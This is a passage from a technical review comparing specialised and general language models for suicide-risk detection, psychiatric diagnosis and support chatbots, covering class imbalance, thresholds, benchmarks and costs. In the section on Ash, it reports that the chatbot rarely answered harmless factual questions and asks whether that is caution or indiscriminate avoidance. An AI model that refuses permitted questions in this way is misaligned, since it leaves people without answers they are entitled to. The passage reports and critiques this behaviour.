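About 31 of the 700 training dialogues were severe and about 100 were moderate. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples, so the model learns both what each category looks like and how common it is.

Suppose a phrase is twice as common in severe dialogues as in moderate ones. Because there are 3.2 times as many moderate dialogues, moderate dialogues containing the phrase still outnumber severe ones by 3.2 to 2, and a model that picks the most probable label chooses "moderate". The phrase would have to be more than 3.2 times as common in severe dialogues to change the label. The model is unlikely to learn such strong signs from only 31 severe examples, which cover few of the ways people express severe risk.

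A prompted general model has not learned these proportions, so it can use "severe" as readily as any other label and may overuse it.

### Class weights

Class weights make errors on rare categories count for more during training. If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, severe and moderate dialogues count equally in total, and the model labels dialogues containing the phrase in the example above "severe". But 3.2 of every 5.2 dialogues with that phrase are moderate, so about 62% of these labels would be wrong.

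Weights also cannot add information that the examples lack. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) trained several classifiers with balanced weights on Reddit posts. Only about 43 posts in each training set expressed suicidal ideation without a plan. The two classifiers based on word counts never assigned that label, although one of them had the second-highest accuracy in the study.

### A lower decision threshold

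A service can flag a message whenever a classifier's probability for "severe" exceeds a threshold, such as 10%, even if another label is more probable. Lowering the threshold finds more of the severe cases but raises more false alarms, and it does not require retraining.

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a message has probability p of being severe, the expected harm of ignoring it is 19p and the expected harm of flagging it is 1 − p. Flagging is better when 19p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 5%. This only works if the model's probabilities are accurate, so that about 5% of messages scored at 5% are severe.

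The wording of a prompt has a similar effect on a generative model. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), GPT-5 with a "bullish" prompt had nearly perfect recall on Reddit posts but an F1 of only 70.9%, which implies that about 45% of its alarms were wrong. A review by Levkovich and Omar (2024), *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, includes an older example, in which GPT-3.5 had 100% recall and 57% precision without examples in its prompt, and 77% recall and 67% precision with them. The F1 scores were almost the same, at 73% and 71%, even though GPT-3.5 missed nearly a quarter of the cases when its prompt included examples. Voting between several models can also raise recall.

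### More severe examples

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa*, used 7,383 sequences of Reddit posts, 348 of them labelled "attempt". The model read five posts and predicted the risk level of the user's next one. Despite class weights and a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, macro-F1 was only 0.354. They then had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each attempt example and added 3,722 newly collected sequences, which several language models labelled by vote. Macro-F1 rose to 0.510.

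Yang and colleagues measured the second score on the enlarged data, so it does not show that the model would find more real attempts. The test portions included paraphrases and machine-labelled posts, and the researchers do not report keeping each paraphrase in the same portion as its original. A fair test would add the new examples only to the training data and score both versions of the model on the original posts.

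Real examples from the setting where a model will be used are better evidence. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention line. Operators had recorded whether each caller was thinking about a suicide method, intending to act or planning suicide, and the researchers counted any of these as high risk. The training set had about 71 high-risk calls out of 237, and the test set had 18 out of 60.

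| Model | High-risk calls found | False alarms among 42 other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-focused 70B model, prompted | 0 of 18 | 0 |
| Arabic-focused 70B model, fine-tuned | 12 of 18 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, English translation | 11 of 18 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, English translation | 16 of 18 | 6 |
| AraBERT, fine-tuned encoder | 15 of 18 | 16 |

AraBERT's false alarms are calculated from its reported recall and macro-F1. The six fine-tuned encoders in the Lebanese study found between 61% and 83% of the high-risk calls, whereas the MHDash encoders found no severe cases. The Lebanese training data had more than twice as many severe examples as MHDash, and they made up 30% of the calls, compared with 4.5% in MHDash. A prompted general model missed every high-risk call, so using a general model does not guarantee that severe cases are found. Fine-tuning let Llama find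 five more high-risk calls without raising more false alarms, but with only 18 high-risk calls, the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### How often an alarm is right

As in the crisis-service example, precision falls when true cases are rarer. It depends on three numbers:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of texts that are true cases, and specificity is the share of other texts that the model correctly does not flag. The table applies the formula to a model that classifies 10,000 texts with 90% recall and 95% specificity.

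| Prevalence | True cases | Found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,500 | 3,150 | 325 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The model tells the two groups apart equally well in every row, but the number of ordinary texts that can trigger a false alarm changes. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to reach about 99.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

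Research datasets mostly resemble the first row. About 36% of the MHDash dialogues concern ideation, behaviour or attempts, 30% of the Lebanese calls were high risk, and about 31% of the Oxford notes, which a model had pre-selected, described self-harm. On the Lebanese test calls, 16 of the fine-tuned Llama model's 22 alarms were correct, or 73%. With the same recall and specificity at 1% prevalence, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

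A model with low precision can still be useful. Six or seven false alarms for each true case may be acceptable if each alarm leads a supervisor to spend a few minutes reading a message, but not if it leads to a call to the police.

### General moderation tools and clinical prompts

Many platforms rely on software companies' moderation tools to detect harmful content of all kinds. Krishnan and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation tool with prompted general models on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels. The lowest, "indicator", covers posts that mention suicide without a clear sign of personal risk.

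The moderation tool scores self-harm content, and the researchers converted those scores into the four levels using hand-chosen cut-offs. The general models received a prompt, written by the psychiatrist, that defined each level and explained the main distinctions. The table gives F1 for each level. The ideation figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, is calculated from its other scores.

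| Level | Posts | Moderation tool, fixed cut-offs | Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | 54 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Behaviour | 123 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | 212 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | 516 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The moderation tool did slightly better on attempts because it used that label so often. A second version, which combined three of the tool's scores, labelled 69 of the 123 behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts as attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much better at telling the levels apart, and most of its errors were one level away from the psychiatrist's label.

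The ranking changes when the task is only to separate the two higher levels from the two lower ones. The second version of the moderation tool had the best F1, 0.86, against 0.84 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Flagging every post would score 0.79, because 65% of the posts were in the higher levels. GPT-4o (0.72) and Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from 2026 (0.77), scored below that, probably because they rated many severe posts too low. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level whenever it was unsure, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but it still labelled only 94 of the 212 attempts correctly.

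The moderation tool did far worse on 405 short statements written by a clinician, including ordinary remarks unrelated to suicide. Its F1 for the higher risk levels fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, while the prompted models scored 0.84 or more. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the tool's low score to false alarms on lower-risk statements, but it must also have missed some high-risk ones. A third of the statements were high risk, so flagging every statement would have given an F1 of 0.50.

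The comparison favours the prompted models because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled the posts and wrote the prompt, so a model that follows the prompt is partly reproducing one person's judgement. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts and never differed from the first by more than one level, which is reassuring but covers only 4% of the data. The study also didn't test a prompt without the clinical definitions, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the definitions and how much from using a general model.

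The study is weaker evidence about specialised models because the researchers trained only a simple classifier on MentalBERT's output instead of fine-tuning an encoder. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.49.

### Large fine-tuned models

The IEEE BigData Cup 2026, a competition on suicide-risk assessment, provided 1,635 labelled posts from 153 users of r/SuicideWatch, of which 114 (7%) were labelled as attempts. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) entered two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned with a form of LoRA. These are specialised models despite their size. Combined, they reached a weighted F1 of 0.84 for grading risk into four levels, compared with 0.76 for MentalRoBERTa with class weights. The researchers kept all of each user's posts on the same side of each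 data split.

They used GPT-5.4 only for a separate task, identifying which of 24 risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness or social support, each post mentioned.

| Model | Macro-F1 on the 24 factors |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.62 |
| MentalRoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.45 |

The GPT-5.4 score has errors in both directions. Feng and colleagues chose the best of three prompts for each factor using the same posts they scored, which inflates it. But the prompts also put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage, because they took their definitions from a US manual for coding violent deaths, while the Qwen prompts used definitions written for the competition's own 24 factors. Nobody tested GPT-5.4 on grading risk, so the score is not evidence of how it would do that task.

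The weighted F1 also does not show whether the Qwen models found the attempts. A model that labelled all 114 attempts "behaviour" but graded every other post correctly would score 0.90, higher than the competition entry's score. Feng and colleagues do not report recall for each level.

Thresholds are hard to set for rare factors. In the work on the 24 factors, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model ranked posts very well, with an average AUC of about 0.96, but its macro-F1 was only 0.70 because some factors appeared in as few as eight posts, too few to set a reliable threshold.

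### Severe cases in group chats

In a group chat, the evidence of risk may be spread over many messages. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, collected 13,312 conversation segments from public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide and sorted them into six categories. Attempts made up 5.9% of the segments. They tested more than 40 general models, and models with nearly the same overall accuracy differed greatly on attempts. DeepSeek-V3 was 75.5% accurate overall and recognised 44.8% of attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8% accurate overall and recognised 81.8%. DeepSeek-R1's advantage on attempts was offset by a much lower score on depressed mood, 50% against DeepSeek-V3's 80%.

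These percentages leave out conversations for which a model gave no readable answer. In a separate run that used 17 models to label data, DeepSeek-R1 gave no usable label for 65% of conversations. If it also left many test conversations unanswered, its 81.8% covers only part of the test set. A live service has to count an unanswered case as a miss or send it to a person.

The models also recognised attempts late. In a further test on 600 conversations, 100 from each category, eight models saw only the first part of each one. With 30% of the conversation, they recognised between 27% and 52% of attempts. Most did far better with the full conversation, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 46% to 93%. They recognised irrelevant conversations at least 87% of the time from the start. A monitor that checks a conversation once, near the beginning, would therefore miss many of the most urgent cases. Most models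 had labelled each of these 600 conversations correctly in full, so the results would probably be worse on ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning helped the smaller models considerably. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from a macro-F1 of 23% to 83%, above GPT-5's 71% with a prompt. But Wang and colleagues report training on labels from the 17-model vote, excluding the 36% of conversations without a clear majority, so their fine-tuned models may have learned mainly to reproduce the vote on the easier cases. The before-and-after comparison also gives only overall scores, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned models found more attempts.

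### What to ask for in a reported result

Judging a claim about severe cases requires the recall for each severity level, the counts behind it and an uncertainty interval. Ma and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their best model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls, a recall of 88.9% with a 95% interval from 67% to 97%, and by listing the false alarms. Macro-F1 would not have been enough, because on two related tasks in their study, a model that flagged no one scored 41% and models that flagged everyone scored 34%.

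Recall estimates for severe cases are less precise when the test set contains fewer of them. If a model finds 90% of 20 severe cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 70% to 97%. With 100 cases, it runs from 83% to 94%. Even if the model finds every severe case, the test needs about 60 of them to rule out a miss rate above 5%.

At 1% prevalence, a service would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled messages to find 100 severe cases. It is more practical to measure recall on a collection of known severe cases and the false-alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary messages. The service can then calculate precision from these two rates and its own prevalence.

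The report should also state the threshold, or the exact prompt used instead, and confirm that the researchers chose it using data outside the test set. It must give recall and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a model can have excellent recall at one threshold and few false alarms at another without having both at any single threshold.

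## Diagnostic questions and conversation

Specialised models do best at sorting text into fixed categories. Their advantage over general models mostly disappears in answering questions about many disorders. In conversation, one purpose-built chatbot gave far fewer harmful replies than general models, but it is very large, and its makers ran the study. Encoders cannot write replies, so developers build specialised models for question answering and conversation by adapting generative models.

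### Applying the diagnostic manual

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnostic criteria. With a psychiatrist's help, the researchers turned the criteria for 23 disorders into a structured database. It records how many symptoms a diagnosis requires, how long they must last and which details separate similar disorders. Three language models then used the database to write 24,750 fictional cases, each with four diagnoses to choose from.

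The cases fall into four groups. The first contains complete clinical summaries, and the second contains patients' own accounts, which leave things out. In the third, the symptoms fit two disorders and the case lacks the detail that would decide between them, so both diagnoses are correct. The fourth and largest group includes that detail, so only one diagnosis is correct. For instance, to tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression, a model has to check whether psychotic symptoms persisted on their own for at least two weeks. In the last two groups, models could choose one or more options, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct answer exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the 22 models.

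| Model | Complete summary (1,725) | Patient's account (3,450) | Two diagnoses fit (6,525) | One diagnosis fits (13,050) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 91 | 15 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 90 | 22 | 70 | 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 88 | 9 | 78 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 88 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 94 | 82 | 45 | 32 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85 | 71 | 40 | 14 | 34 |
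| Qwen 3, 8B | 90 | 78 | 55 | 3 | 33 |
| MentaLLaMA, 13B | 52 | 47 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| MentaLLaMA, 7B | 31 | 31 | 2 | 26 | 20 |

When a case summary gave all the evidence in clinical language, a general model with 14 billion parameters did as well as GPT-5.1. Size mattered more when patients described their own symptoms. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters scored on average 10.6 points lower on the patients' accounts than on the summaries, while larger models scored 3.7 points lower.

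No model was good at judging whether the evidence settled the diagnosis. Qwen 3 probably named two or more disorders almost every time, which would explain why it did fairly well when two fitted and failed when only one did. GPT-5 mini tended to name only one. A model that always named both candidates would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other, and its 50% average would beat all 22 models tested, the best of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47.5%. The overall score hides this because 53% of the test cases have a single right answer, which favours models that tend to commit to one diagnosis.

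Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failure. When the prompt told models to choose exactly one answer, all of them did well on cases with one correct diagnosis. In the main test, where the prompt allowed more than one answer, models often confused disorders that share symptoms. They mixed up major depression with adjustment disorder and bipolar disorder, and often missed persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depression mainly in how long it lasts. They also had trouble distinguishing between schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features.

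MentaLLaMA was the only specialised model in the test, and its 7-billion-parameter version scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the summaries. The researchers blame its older base model, Llama 2, which dates from 2023. They did not test Llama 2 itself, so their results cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of the mental-health training.

### Looking up the criteria

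Developers can also give a general model the diagnostic manual to search. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a tool that works this way. GPT-3.5 picks out the symptoms in a case, a search finds similar criteria in a database copied from the manual, and GPT-3.5 checks each match. The tool then ranks the disorders. CapyEngine is a general model with a specialised database, since GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned for this task.

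Wang and Jiang compared it with ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians, one of them a trainee, on 35 case questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. Each had to list about ten possible diagnoses.

| Cases where the correct diagnosis was | CapyEngine | ChatGPT-4o | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 17 | 11 | 20 |
| In the first five | 20 | 35 | 29 |
| In the first ten | 22 | 35 | 29 |

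ChatGPT-4o always had the right answer among its first five but put it first in fewer than a third of cases. It was prompted to list the "top ten potential diagnoses" but not explicitly to rank them by likelihood, which may explain the gap. With 35 cases, the differences in first-place accuracy could also be due to chance.

The comparison cannot show whether the database helped, because CapyEngine used GPT-3.5, an older model than ChatGPT-4o. Wang and Jiang acknowledge that testing GPT-3.5 without the database would have isolated its effect. They also warn that ChatGPT-4o may have been trained on the exam questions. CapyEngine's accuracy fell less than ChatGPT-4o's as the standard got stricter, which they consider a strength, but it had less room to fall because it found only 22 of 35 answers under the loosest standard.

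Exam cases also supply the facts all at once, but a clinician has to ask for them. Newer benchmarks such as *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) and *DIPSY* (2026) test how models gather information, and *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) applies specialised training to that task.

### Training small models to reason

MentaLLaMA's poor results do not rule out a better specialised model built on a newer base. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to build one by applying their method, ClinMPO, to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

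They first fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 7,112 psychiatric exam questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A separate 8-billion-parameter model scored the answers using a marking scheme written by five psychiatry experts. An answer earns 0 or 2 points on each of five clinical items: causes, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment. It also gains or loses 1 point for clarity and 1 for logical organisation, so scores run from −2 to 12.

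Training depends on how each answer compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If three answers score 6, 8 and 10, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the advantages are −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The model becomes more likely to write the 10-point answer and less likely to write the 6-point one. Training limits the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting model.

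The scoring model, which supplied the reward, learned the scheme from 18,569 examples that GPT-5 wrote from 4,474 psychiatry articles. Experts found 17% of a sample of these examples unacceptable. The scoring model and a panel of three clinicians also compared pairs of new answers. When both had a preference, they agreed every time on clarity, 97% of the time on organisation and 72% of the time on clinical accuracy, which matters most.

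The table gives accuracy on 1,737 test questions. Under "Rewarded for correct answers", the reward depended only on whether the model chose the right option.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Rewarded for correct answers | ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 24.8% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 28.3% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 32.4% |

ClinMPO added 5.64 points to the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.09 to the 8-billion one. (Averaged over the diagnostic categories with at least 30 questions, the gains were 5.52 and 4.30 points.) More than half of each gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. The clinical marking scheme added 1.8 points to the smaller model and 1.3 to the larger, compared with rewarding correct answers.

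The scores are low because of how Lin and colleagues chose the test questions. They gave 8,849 questions to 13 general models, used those that at least nine models answered correctly for training, and kept the rest for testing. Qwen3-8B was one of the 13, so its mistakes helped determine which questions were in the test, which lowers its score and exaggerates the gain from training it. The 4-billion-parameter model was not one of the 13, so its gain is more trustworthy.

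The p-value for the 8-billion-parameter model implies that the trained version correctly answered about 410 questions that the base model had got wrong, and missed about 340 that the base model had got right. Whether the base model answered a question correctly therefore told us almost nothing about whether the trained model would. Both versions may often have been close to guessing on questions this hard.

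Lin and colleagues report that their 8-billion model beat the average of 300 senior medical students (30.9%), came close to GPT-4o (32.9%) and ranked first among 31 open-source entries. That ranking does not include stronger general models. GPT-5 answered 7,919 of the original 8,849 questions correctly. Even if it got all 7,112 training questions right, it answered at least 807 of the test questions correctly, or 46%. The same calculation gives a score of at least 42% for DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public. The specialised model was well behind both.

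The explanations did improve after training. Three clinicians, who did not know which model had written which answer, found fewer clinical errors than before on 49% of 521 questions and more on 22%. Training also left general medical knowledge intact, and the models with at least 1.7 billion parameters improved by 0.1 to 1.7 points on three sets of non-psychiatric exam questions.

### How fine-tuning can damage general ability

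Earlier specialised models lost general ability. In 2023, *PsyEval* compared three fine-tuned models with the 7-billion-parameter models they were based on. One test had 153 multiple-choice questions about responding to a mental-health crisis. In another, GPT-4 rated the fluency of the models' replies to people seeking help on a Chinese counselling site. Human counsellors scored 2.90.

| Model | Crisis questions correct | Fluency of replies |
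|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 119 of 153 | 2.65 |
| MentaLLaMA (from Llama 2) | 82 | 1.55 |
| Alpaca | 86 | 2.31 |
| Mental-Alpaca (from Alpaca) | 85 | 1.50 |
| MedAlpaca (from Alpaca) | 82 | 1.48 |

The fine-tuned models often returned nothing or repeated themselves. Only MentaLLaMA clearly lost crisis knowledge, since the two Alpaca versions scored within four questions of the original. All three became less fluent, although the Chinese text may explain some of that, because these models worked mainly in English.

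This loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because a model uses the same parameters for everything it does, and ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for getting worse at other tasks. The format of the training examples matters too. Xu and colleagues trained Mental-Alpaca on six labelling tasks, where the right answer is always a category. A model trained on many such examples can learn to stop after a few words, even when someone asks for help.

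Developers can limit the damage by mixing general examples into the training data, by penalising drift from the original model or by training fewer parameters, as Lin and colleagues did with LoRA. The damage matters a great deal for a chatbot but little for an encoder that only assigns one set of labels.

### A chatbot built for emotional support

Slingshot AI trained its support chatbot, Ash, on psychotherapy data and expert-annotated examples. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with six general models. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth received research funding from the company.

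The researchers used ten prompts on each of three subjects, ran each prompt 100 times and had a language model judge whether each reply was potentially harmful. The table gives the share of replies it judged potentially harmful.

| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
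| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |

Ash had the lowest rate on every subject except substance use, where DeepSeek V3 did better. The gap on self-harm is too large to dismiss, but the 1,000 replies per subject all come from ten prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. GPT-5's 12% could come from just two prompts. The researchers ran every model without instructions or added safety tools, so the results do not describe ChatGPT or Ash as the public uses them.

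Ash also rarely gave direct answers to harmless questions. On four factual questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, it answered directly 5% of the time, while the three GPT models always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with at least 84% for the GPT models. Stamatis and colleagues say this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and clinicians have not yet rated whether the replies were appropriate.

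According to Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional article from the company that supplies the computing, Ash switches between models of 32 to 235 billion parameters during a conversation. The largest builds on Qwen3-235B and has about 2,000 times as many parameters as MentalRoBERTa. The study of Ash therefore offers no evidence about small models. It also did not test the original Qwen3-235B, so it cannot show how much of Ash's caution came from the psychological training.

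### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also sampled 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. A language model flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate risk classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

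The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. That figure includes 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.8%.

Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations to look for cases the flagging had missed. Six involved risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures affect at most about 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% could mean that Ash fails in half of the conversations that involve risk. With six successes out of six, the 95% interval for the share of these conversations in which Ash provides crisis resources runs from 54% to 100%. The audit did not include a general model, so it does not show whether Ash is safer than one in everyday use.

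### Where breadth helps and where narrow training helps

For diagnostic questions, the choice of base model matters more than specialised training. Two general models of the same size, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, differed by 13 points on Lin and colleagues' full exam set, with 82% and 69% of their answers correct. Specialised training with ClinMPO added 4 to 6 points, though on harder questions.

A general model's broad knowledge helps most when a task requires comparing many disorders. The database behind *MENTALBENCH* has 87 entries for telling one disorder from another. If a small model needed 100 labelled examples for each, roughly what RoBERTa seemed to need per category in the Oxford self-harm study, experts would have to label 8,700 cases. A general model has already learned most of the criteria. Larger models also have an advantage with patients' own accounts, because people describe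 the same symptom in many ways.

Narrow training helps when developers want one consistent behaviour that they can demonstrate with examples and that general models do not show by default. Two such behaviours are declining to give harmful details about self-harm and applying a particular dataset's labelling rule. The model may also apply the behaviour where it does not belong, as Ash seems to have done with factual questions. A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on a test of harmful replies, so a fair test must also count how often a model answers the questions it should.

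## Working out cost and data protection

When two models are about equally accurate, the choice often depends on what they cost and where the text is sent. A specialised model costs a lot to set up but very little for each text it classifies. A general frontier model is cheaper to set up, but its provider charges for every call.

The upfront costs of a specialised model are expert labelling, training and installation. The team then pays for the machine that runs it and for upkeep, such as labelling new examples when the categories change. With a general model, the team pays for the tokens it sends and receives, and staff have to write a prompt and check the answers against labelled examples.

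### Measured prices and speeds

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. None of the four tasks concerned mental health. The models judged whether film reviews (IMDB) and short passages from reviews (SST-2) were positive, and sorted news articles (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) by subject. The encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, while the general models received a short prompt listing the labels. Each cell gives macro-F1 in percent, the cost of classifying a million texts and the median time per text. The general models' figures are for prompts without examples.

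| Task and test set | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 12,500 | 94.8 / $33 / 0.62 s | 96.1 / $843 / 0.34 s | 96.5 / $1,175 / 1.31 s |
| SST-2, 10,103 | 93.6 / $7 / 0.13 s | 87.0 / $192 / 0.38 s | 91.8 / $327 / 1.39 s |
| AG News, 3,800 | 94.6 / $10 / 0.19 s | 87.9 / $276 / 0.41 s | 91.4 / $441 / 1.43 s |
| DBPedia, 7,000 | 99.3 / $11 / 0.21 s | 96.1 / $463 / 0.41 s | 98.8 / $752 / 1.13 s |

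RoBERTa was more accurate on three of the four tasks. GPT-4o cost 26 to 42 times as much per text, and Claude 36 to 69 times. Adding examples to the prompt raised Claude's score on SST-2 to 94.4, matching the best encoder, but nearly doubled the cost.

According to the abstract, encoders have 10 to 100 times lower cost and latency (the time a user waits for an answer). The figures support this for cost but not for latency. GPT-4o answered faster than RoBERTa on IMDB, and the largest latency gap between an encoder and a general model was about 14-fold. The encoders ran on two ordinary processor cores without a graphics processor, and RoBERTa took almost five times as long on a full film review as on a short passage. Long psychiatric notes would slow it down further. A one-second delay matters in a live chat but not when a hospital processes its archive overnight.

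An encoder's cost is its running time multiplied by the rental price of the machine. For RoBERTa on IMDB, this is 0.622 seconds × $0.000053 per second, or $0.000033 per review. A general model's cost depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. GPT-4o read 333 tokens per review at $2.50 per million and wrote one token at $10 per million, for a total of $0.00084. These were the list prices on 22 January 2026, so a new calculation would need current ones.

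The encoder figures exclude training and labelling costs and apply only to a machine that is always busy. Keeping that machine on all year at the same rates would cost about $1,670. A service with 1,000 messages a day would pay about $0.0046 per message, more than five times what GPT-4o cost per film review. A small service therefore needs hosting that charges only for the seconds used, or a machine it already owns.

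Valdes Gonzalez also ranks the models by a single score, F1 divided by cost, with a further reduction for slow answers. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, came first on every task, even IMDB, where it was the least accurate model. Random guessing would score higher still, because it would cost almost nothing. The score is a poor guide for mental-health work, where errors are expensive. On IMDB, Claude made about 16 fewer mistakes than RoBERTa per 1,000 reviews and cost $1.14 more, so it would be the cheaper choice if each mistake cost more than about seven cents, and a few minutes of a clinician's time costs far more than that.

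### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of texts at which a specialised model's savings per text have paid for its upfront cost:

break-even volume = fixed cost / (cost per general call − cost per specialised call)

Suppose a specialised model costs $20,000 to build and $0.0001 per text, and a general model costs $0.002 per text. The specialised model saves $0.0019 per text, so it breaks even at about 10.5 million texts. A service with 1,000 messages a day would take 29 years to reach that volume. Even classifying all 5.2 million notes in the Oxford self-harm study once with the general model would cost about $10,400.

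Longer texts and answers lower the break-even volume. At GPT-4o's January 2026 prices, a prompt and note totalling 3,000 tokens and a 500-token written rationale would cost $0.0125, which would put the break-even volume at about 1.6 million texts.

### Why labels often cost the most

Training an encoder is cheap. Valdes Gonzalez's RoBERTa trained on 25,000 reviews in about eight minutes and on 560,000 encyclopedia entries in under an hour, using one powerful graphics processor. Expert time costs much more. The figures in the next table are invented but plausible. They assume that two experts each spend three minutes on a note at $100 an hour, so each labelled note costs $10.

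| Upfront cost | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled notes for training or for writing the prompt | 1,200 notes, $12,000 | 200 notes, $2,000 |
| Labelled notes for testing | 300 notes, $3,000 | 300 notes, $3,000 |
| Other staff time | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $8,000 |

Labelling accounts for three-quarters of the specialised model's upfront cost. Over 10,000 notes, the upfront cost is $2.00 per note for the specialised model and $0.80 for the general one. The general model's calls add only $0.002 per note, so the price per call hardly affects the total cost at this volume.

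The general model also has upfront costs, so the fixed cost in the formula should be the difference between the two models' upfront costs. With a difference of $12,000, the break-even volume falls from 10.5 million to 6.3 million texts.

Measuring a prompted model's miss rate requires labelled texts. If 7% of texts are severe, experts would have to label about 860 to find the roughly 60 severe cases needed to rule out a 5% miss rate, which would cost $8,600 in this example. Both models need this test, so it does not affect the break-even volume, but it can cost more than writing the prompt.

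An institution that already has labels, as hospitals do for diagnosis codes, would have no labelling costs. The difference in the table would then be only $2,000, and the specialised model would break even after about 1.1 million texts.

### Falling prices

General models are rapidly becoming cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

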